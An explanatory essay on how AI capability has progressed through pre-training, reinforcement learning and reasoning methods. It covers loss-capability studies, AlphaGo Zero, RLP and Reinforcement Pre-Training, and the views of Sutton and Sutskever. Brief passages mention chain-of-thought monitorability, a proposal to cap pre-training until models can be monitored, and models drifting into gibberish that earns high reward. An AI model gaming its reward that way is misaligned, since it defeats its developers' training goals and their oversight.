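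Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' knowledge cut-offs, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. A simple formula then fitted the scores well, with an R² of 0.90:

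score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Here b is the effect of loss among models released at the same time, and c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data made little difference.

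The formula doesn't show that post-training accounts for 52% of progress and pre-training for the other 48%, because the release date stands in for everything that improves over time without lowering loss, including longer reasoning when a model is used. Companies that get better at pre-training probably also get better at post-training, so the formula may attribute some of the gains from post-training to loss. A base model whose mid-training included other models' reasoning traces may also have lower loss partly because of those models' reinforcement learning.

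All 19 models already reasoned in writing, so the estimate leaves out the one-off jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, after post-training, a model now tends to be considerably more capable than one from a year before with the same loss. The earlier study correlating compression with test scores could not have shown this, because it covered only base models.

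How much progress comes from pre-training also matters for policy, because Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits on how far they lower pre-training loss until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that post-training could still produce large advances and that companies could game the measure.

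### Better base models gain more from reinforcement learning

Magic pre-trained two versions of its V5 model, one with about ten times the computing power of the other. It then briefly trained both on maths with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The table compares them with two open models on 400 private competition problems, which Magic describes as harder than the AIME. Lower is better in the middle two columns.

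| Model | Bits per byte, private code | Bits per byte, worked maths solutions | Problems solved after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.203 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic V5, smaller run | 0.202 | 0.647 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.678 | 65% |
| Magic V5, larger run | 0.194 | 0.587 | 72% |

Magic's larger model had modestly better compression than its smaller one and solved more than twice as many problems. The two models may not have had quite equal reinforcement learning, since Magic measured it as a share of each model's pre-training compute, and the same share is about ten times as much compute for the larger model. But both reinforcement learning runs were small compared with those of leading developers. Magic thinks the other companies in its comparison used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, yet its larger model outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro.

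This fits the view that reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. It also suggests why a company with a good reinforcement learning method might still spend heavily on pre-training.

The other comparisons in the table support Kaplan. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Magic's smaller run compress code almost equally well, but the share of problems they solve ranges from 27% to 65%. Nemotron 3 predicts worked maths solutions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro but solves fewer than half as many problems. Magic suspects that Nvidia had a good base model but weaker post-training.

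Progress can't be divided neatly between pre-training and reinforcement learning if each makes the other more effective. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, so it solves about 1% of such problems. Suppose also that better pre-training would halve its error rate per step, and so would reinforcement learning. Either improvement alone raises the success rate to 12%, and both together raise it to 36%. Whichever comes first seems to add 11 percentage points and whichever comes second 24, although each halves the error rate per step. The gains from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 may look large partly because developers applied it to base models that pre-training had already made good.

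### Reasoning without writing it down

Loss seems to be a particularly good guide to what a model can work out before it writes anything. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Writing out its steps lets it do more calculation in total and use earlier steps in later ones. If a user asks for only the last digit of 7 × 8 + 5, the network has to multiply, add and pick out the 1 within the calculation for a single token.

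*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. One would expect this, because developers measure loss by having the model predict every token of the test text immediately, without writing notes first. A model that can fit more reasoning steps into each prediction will predict tokens that depend on several steps, such as the value a function returns.

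overfeed.news reports a related claim from Pachocki, that written reasoning doesn't reduce the perplexity a model achieves. If extra writing could replace better pre-training in every respect, a reasoning model should be able to think for a while before each token and predict it better. That it can't suggests pre-training supplies something that longer reasoning does not. But there may be a more ordinary explanation. Developers train models to reason towards correct answers, and they may never have trained them to reason towards accurate probabilities for the next token of somebody else's code.

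The distinction may also explain why two indices of overall capability show no matching change in trend in 2026, even though OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Suppose an index reflects both what a model can do without writing and how much it gains from writing. In 2025, the gain from writing might have grown quickly while ability without writing barely changed, and in 2026 it might have been the other way round. The index could then have risen at a steady rate through both years.

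If that account is right, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 is a real advance in pre-training, but people who use the models with long written reasoning would notice less improvement than the loss curve suggests.

### Has pre-training stalled?

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, did much to spread the idea that pre-training had little more to offer. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training models, the GPT-4.5 team thought of pre-training as compression and insisted on loss over benchmarks as the core measure of progress. The model succeeded by that measure, with a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o. But o1, which had come out less than three months before GPT-4.5, was more capable, and o3 soon extended the lead. OpenAI's next few models had higher loss than GPT-4.5.

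A pre-training plateau could mean that loss had stopped falling or that lowering it had stopped being useful. GPT-4.5 is evidence against both, since it lowered the loss and scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. It did show that reasoning training offered larger gains at the time. Raschka says he argued throughout 2025 that pre-training wasn't plateauing but had become boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. He takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation.

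Figures from 2026 strongly suggest that pre-training has not stalled. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from around GPT-4's level to about 0.76, and the loss of Anthropic's models has fallen too. Pre-training has also become more efficient. Magic's smaller run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with about a fiftieth of the computing power.

OpenAI may not keep improving this quickly, however. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pre-training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, while large training runs usually take three or four. That would have left time to fix old problems, apply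 the accumulated research, and then use computing power that was already available but needed a working method.

If gw is right, the flat stretch reflects OpenAI's difficulties rather than a limit on pre-training, and the steep stretch includes a backlog that the company can clear only once. gw calls this a default explanation and doesn't claim to have proved it. It seems plausible, and Anthropic's curve could help test it, since there is no reason for Anthropic to have had the same problems at the same time.

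How long pre-training can keep improving may depend on the supply of good text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best-known public recipe and public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination of recipe and dataset. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Comparing loss would have been misleading, because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its own training data.

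Over six years, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered little, since much of it made very large training runs possible. Selecting data carefully may also matter less for a large network, which has room to learn from text of mixed quality.

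Developers can't keep selecting from the same web pages indefinitely, and people don't write new text fast enough to keep up with larger training runs. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can make up the difference. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pre-training to run out, although they have no particular reason to think it is running out now.

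## Must the missing training be trial and error, or would better text do?

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, think that even unlimited human writing would not be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems must learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Other researchers keep next-token prediction but improve the text, or reward a model for thinking before it predicts.

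### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton expect that an AI can become competent at many tasks by imitating people, but not superhuman at the most important ones. No corpus contains a theorem that nobody has proved. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and more text from the same period wouldn't have corrected it. People corrected such ideas by running experiments.

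Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an answer that nobody has tried, because the AI then can't discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. An assistant that suggests cake recipes should learn from whether people enjoyed the cake. They call that kind of feedback a grounded reward.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof got nearly all of its data from experience, generating 100 million formal proofs by working with a proof checker, but it started with about 100,000 proofs written by people.

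Sutton doesn't think language models are a good place to begin. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal to make one reply better than another. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a useful start because it then gets some answers right and can learn from those. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be about something the system can check, and that pre-training doesn't define a right answer.

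That is a fair description of a base model, but reinforcement learning can supply the goal afterwards. The experiments on coverage support Patel because reinforcement learning worked when the model already succeeded occasionally and mostly failed otherwise. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics closer to planning than to learning how the world works, so the new proofs of 2026 don't refute him.

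The two also disagree about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right, AGI as most people define it has to do the work of engineers and lawyers, which depends heavily on learning from others.

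### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case of experience beating imitation is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 simulated lines of play, which usually leads to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

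loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and v the predicted one. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the probability the search gave it.

The second term is cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use. So AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by prediction, but it predicts the choices of a stronger player, which is the network itself combined with search. As the network improves, the search improves too, and this gives the network better moves to predict.

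For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. Its top prediction matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time on a separate set of professional games. The self-taught network matched 49.0% after three days, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days. Yet with the same kind of search, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. A player who is better than the professionals will sometimes disagree with them, so above a certain level, predicting people and playing well become different skills. The comparison may slightly understate how well imitation works, because the human games used for training were played by amateurs.

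After three days of training without human games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But a program that starts from human games can also surpass human players. AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games first, beat top professionals 60–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also relied on some hand-designed features, so we can't tell how much the human games held it back.

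Go is also unusually well suited to this method. The program had the exact rules, a list of legal moves and an automatic way to score finished games, and the search needed all of them. Without search, the larger network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games.)

A doctor can't accurately simulate 1,600 courses of treatment before choosing one, and a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They propose that a neural network choose and combine real measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", these might be heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the choice. But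 such a network would have to understand what the user wants, and pre-training on text is the best known way to teach it that.

### Does imitation trap later learning?

Han and colleagues argue that pre-training on passive text can leave a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different way of reasoning would be better. AlphaGo differed from its self-taught successors in several ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on a 9 × 9 Go board. One program learned only through reinforcement learning. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from what it had learned by imitation.

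The program trained from scratch won every game against a player that had only imitated. Against the players that had both kinds of training, it won 66% of games when the penalty strength β was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same optimal play. The experiment therefore shows that holding a program close to human play weakens it, but not that imitation does lasting damage.

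They reply that developers generally can't drop the penalty for language models, because without it the models drift into gibberish that earns a high reward. That seems too strong when the reward is hard to cheat. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model for 1,000 steps without such a penalty, and its test scores rose.

Han and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Before further training, it scored 89% on new questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%, while fine-tuning on bare answers followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer without working anything out, which left little reasoning for reinforcement learning to reward. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers. But both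 versions started from the same pre-trained model, so this comparison can't show that pre-training was harmful.

The most serious objection to their proposal is that reinforcement learning from scratch looks hopeless in natural language. A vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁶ ten-token sequences, so an untrained network would essentially never write a correct solution for training to reward.

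Han and colleagues agree, and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols. With ten symbols, a random four-symbol answer is right once in 10,000 attempts on average, which is frequent enough for training to begin. The developer would then gradually make the tasks harder and the vocabulary larger. To move to natural language, the developer could keep the network's middle layers, where the reasoning presumably happens, and retrain the layers that read and write tokens. Facts would go into a separate memory that the model learns to search.

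Han and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that the reasoning could carry over. In some studies, models did better at language after training on code first. Another found that a network with random middle layers can learn modular arithmetic when only the layers for reading and writing tokens are trained. The code studies used next-token prediction, so they support transfer but not the use of reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues concede that badly chosen artificial tasks could be as limiting as passive text, and they haven't trained a language model this way.

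### Changing the text

Han and colleagues object to text that leaves out the reasoning, so a less radical remedy might be to add it. Instead of "3 × 4 = 12", a developer can train a model on "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12". Han and colleagues expect a model to learn multiplication better from the second version, but they see no large supply of such text except what reinforcement learning could generate. Developers have since found a large supply in the output of other models, such as the reasoning traces used in Olmo 3's mid-training.

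Developers can do the same for actions by recording everything a trained agent saw and did, including error messages and failed attempts, and adding the recordings to mid-training. A model that predicts the whole recording has to predict how the environment responded to each action, which Sutton says language models don't learn to do. This has worked on a small scale with bandit problems, where a model learned to explore by imitating records of UCB.

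Such recordings also avoid most of the stock-trader problem, in which an imitator copies decisions without the private information behind them. They contain everything the agent observed, though not what it already knew. If an agent remembers an obscure software fault and fixes it without looking anything up, a model that lacks this knowledge may learn from the recording to make confident fixes without checking.

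In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its knowledge. Silver and Sutton make the narrower claim that an agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating data.

But the method can change. A developer can train an agent, record its work, train the next model on the recordings, improve that model by reinforcement learning and repeat. AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop, in which the network kept learning to predict the moves of a stronger player that it had helped to create. The developer's loop still needs trial and error to make each agent better than the last, but prediction can pass on what the agents learned.

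### Rewarding thought during pre-training

Next-token training is already a very simple kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model guesses the next token by sampling from its own probabilities. If the actual token has probability p, the guess is right with probability p. Give a right guess a reward of 1/p and a wrong one nothing. The average adjustment to the weights is then

p × (1/p) × ∇log p = ∇log p

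where ∇log p is the direction that raises log p fastest. This is exactly the adjustment that next-token training makes. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) starts from this equivalence and changes the reward, to test how the resulting probabilities affect exploration in later reinforcement learning.

Ordinary pre-training gives the model no chance to do anything before it predicts the next token. An earlier method, Quiet-STaR, has the model write a hidden thought at every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Quiet-STaR blends the predictions made with and without the thought.

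Dong and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, uses a simpler reward. The model reads part of a text, reasons in writing and predicts the next token. It makes eight attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. A small model first picks out the tokens that are hard to predict, because easy ones, such as the "of" in "in front of", don't require reasoning.

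Researchers trained a model on 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions. Before training, the model predicted the right token 41.6% of the time on the easiest of three test sets when it answered directly, but only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training, it scored 45.1% with reasoning. On the hardest set, it scored 23.8% with reasoning after training, compared with 20.4% for direct answers before training.

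This suggests that, with suitable training, written reasoning can help a model predict the next token, despite Pachocki's claim about perplexity. But Dong and colleagues measured only how often the model's answer was right, not the probabilities it assigned, so they haven't refuted him. Their model had also learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output before the experiment began, so the result doesn't show what the method would do for an ordinary base model.

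Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, start from base models and use a finer reward. Their method, developed mainly at Nvidia, works like this:

1. Choose a position in an ordinary document. Suppose the text so far is "8633 is 89 times" and the next token is "97".
2. The model writes two or more short thoughts. One might carry out the division, while another only notes that the text is about multiplication.
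3. The model predicts the next token after each thought. Suppose "97" gets a probability of 0.8 after the first thought and 0.2 after the second.
4. A second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights, predicts the same token without a thought. Suppose it gives "97" a probability of 0.2.
5. Each thought earns the improvement in log-probability:

   reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p(next token | text)

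   The first thought earns log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the second earns 0.
6. The thoughts are scored against each other. With G thoughts,

   score = G/(G − 1) × (reward − average reward)

   which gives 1.39 and −1.39 here. Training makes the first thought more likely and the second less likely.

The reward is how much a thought reduces the loss on that token, so the method works on any text and needs no answer key. But the prediction without a thought is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels out of the scores. Training therefore favours the best thought in each group, even when all of them make the prediction worse than not thinking would.

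Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a billion tokens of general text, choosing one position per document. The table shows average scores on maths and science tests. All three versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Extra training | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token training on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
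| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Writing thoughts takes a lot of computing power, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP kept its advantage when the ordinary version got 35 times as much text to make up for this. RLP's lead over the untouched model fell from 5.7 to 3.2 percentage points with post-training, although they say the gains "compound". Post-training would therefore have brought out much of the early gain anyway. Before post-training, RLP was only one point ahead of ordinary training in maths. Most of its lead came from science and general knowledge, partly because ordinary training had made the model worse at one large multiple-choice test.

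The pattern was stronger in a 12-billion-weight Nvidia model. RLP raised the model's average from 42.8 to 61.3, but RLP's lead in science fell from 23 points to under 6 after post-training. Such a large early jump from so little text suggests that RLP mostly taught the model to use what it already knew. The remaining lead is worth having, and may be a lasting benefit of learning to think earlier.

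*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines both approaches. A teacher model adds thoughts to pre-training text, and the new model learns to imitate them on half of that text. It then writes its own thoughts, and reinforcement learning rewards it for predicting the passage that follows.

### Does this still count as pre-training?

If pre-training means next-token prediction on a large body of text, then training on recordings of agents counts as pre-training. The new model never acts during training and gets no reward. But somebody had to train the agents by trial and error first, so a developer who relies on their recordings has shown that prediction can copy the agents' abilities, but not that prediction alone can create them.

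Human text raises the same problem in a milder form. A chemistry textbook summarises centuries of experiments, many of them failures, and nobody accuses a student of cheating for learning from it. If a model may fairly learn from people's trial and error, it is hard to see why learning from another model's should disqualify it. Who wrote the text shouldn't matter if the question is whether a predictor can be generally intelligent, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether a company could do without reinforcement learning.

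RLP is the reverse case: the text can be entirely human, but the model learns from its own attempts, so this is reinforcement learning even though it happens during pre-training. Yang describes a method closer to pre-training alone, in which a model trained on a fixed amount of human text writes more text for its own pre-training, without help from any instruction-tuned model. The only trial and error involved is what people had already written down.

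### Sutskever's predictions and 2026

Sutskever argued in 2023 that good compression should lead to useful abilities, but he later became a prominent advocate of the view that pre-training was running out. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he predicted that pre-training as we know it would end. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. In November 2025, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow. He expected a 100-fold increase in scale to improve models but not transform them.

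OpenAI's loss curve seemed to support Sutskever until early 2026, then fell faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. That drop also counts against Silver and Sutton's 2025 statement that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", unless much of OpenAI's newer training text came from models. Human text is still finite, but developers have found ways to get more out of it. Sutskever's prediction of an age of research has held up better. If gw is right about OpenAI, two years of accumulated research produced much of the improvement. Pre-training "as we know it" has arguably ended too, now that many developers finish it with text written by other models.

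Sutskever's other complaint, which he also applied to reinforcement learning, was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. He expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and did nearly as well to have the better career. He also suspected that developers were designing their reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind.

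Some 2026 models, such as Kimi K2.5, look very much like the first student. Kimi K2.5 did well on ordinary Python projects but badly in obscure programming languages. The strongest models fit the comparison less well. GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games more efficiently than the typical human tester when its earlier reasoning was preserved. It had far more training than any person gets, so Sutskever could still say that people learn more from less. But people who use an AI system for work mostly care how quickly it learns that work, not how much text it was trained on.
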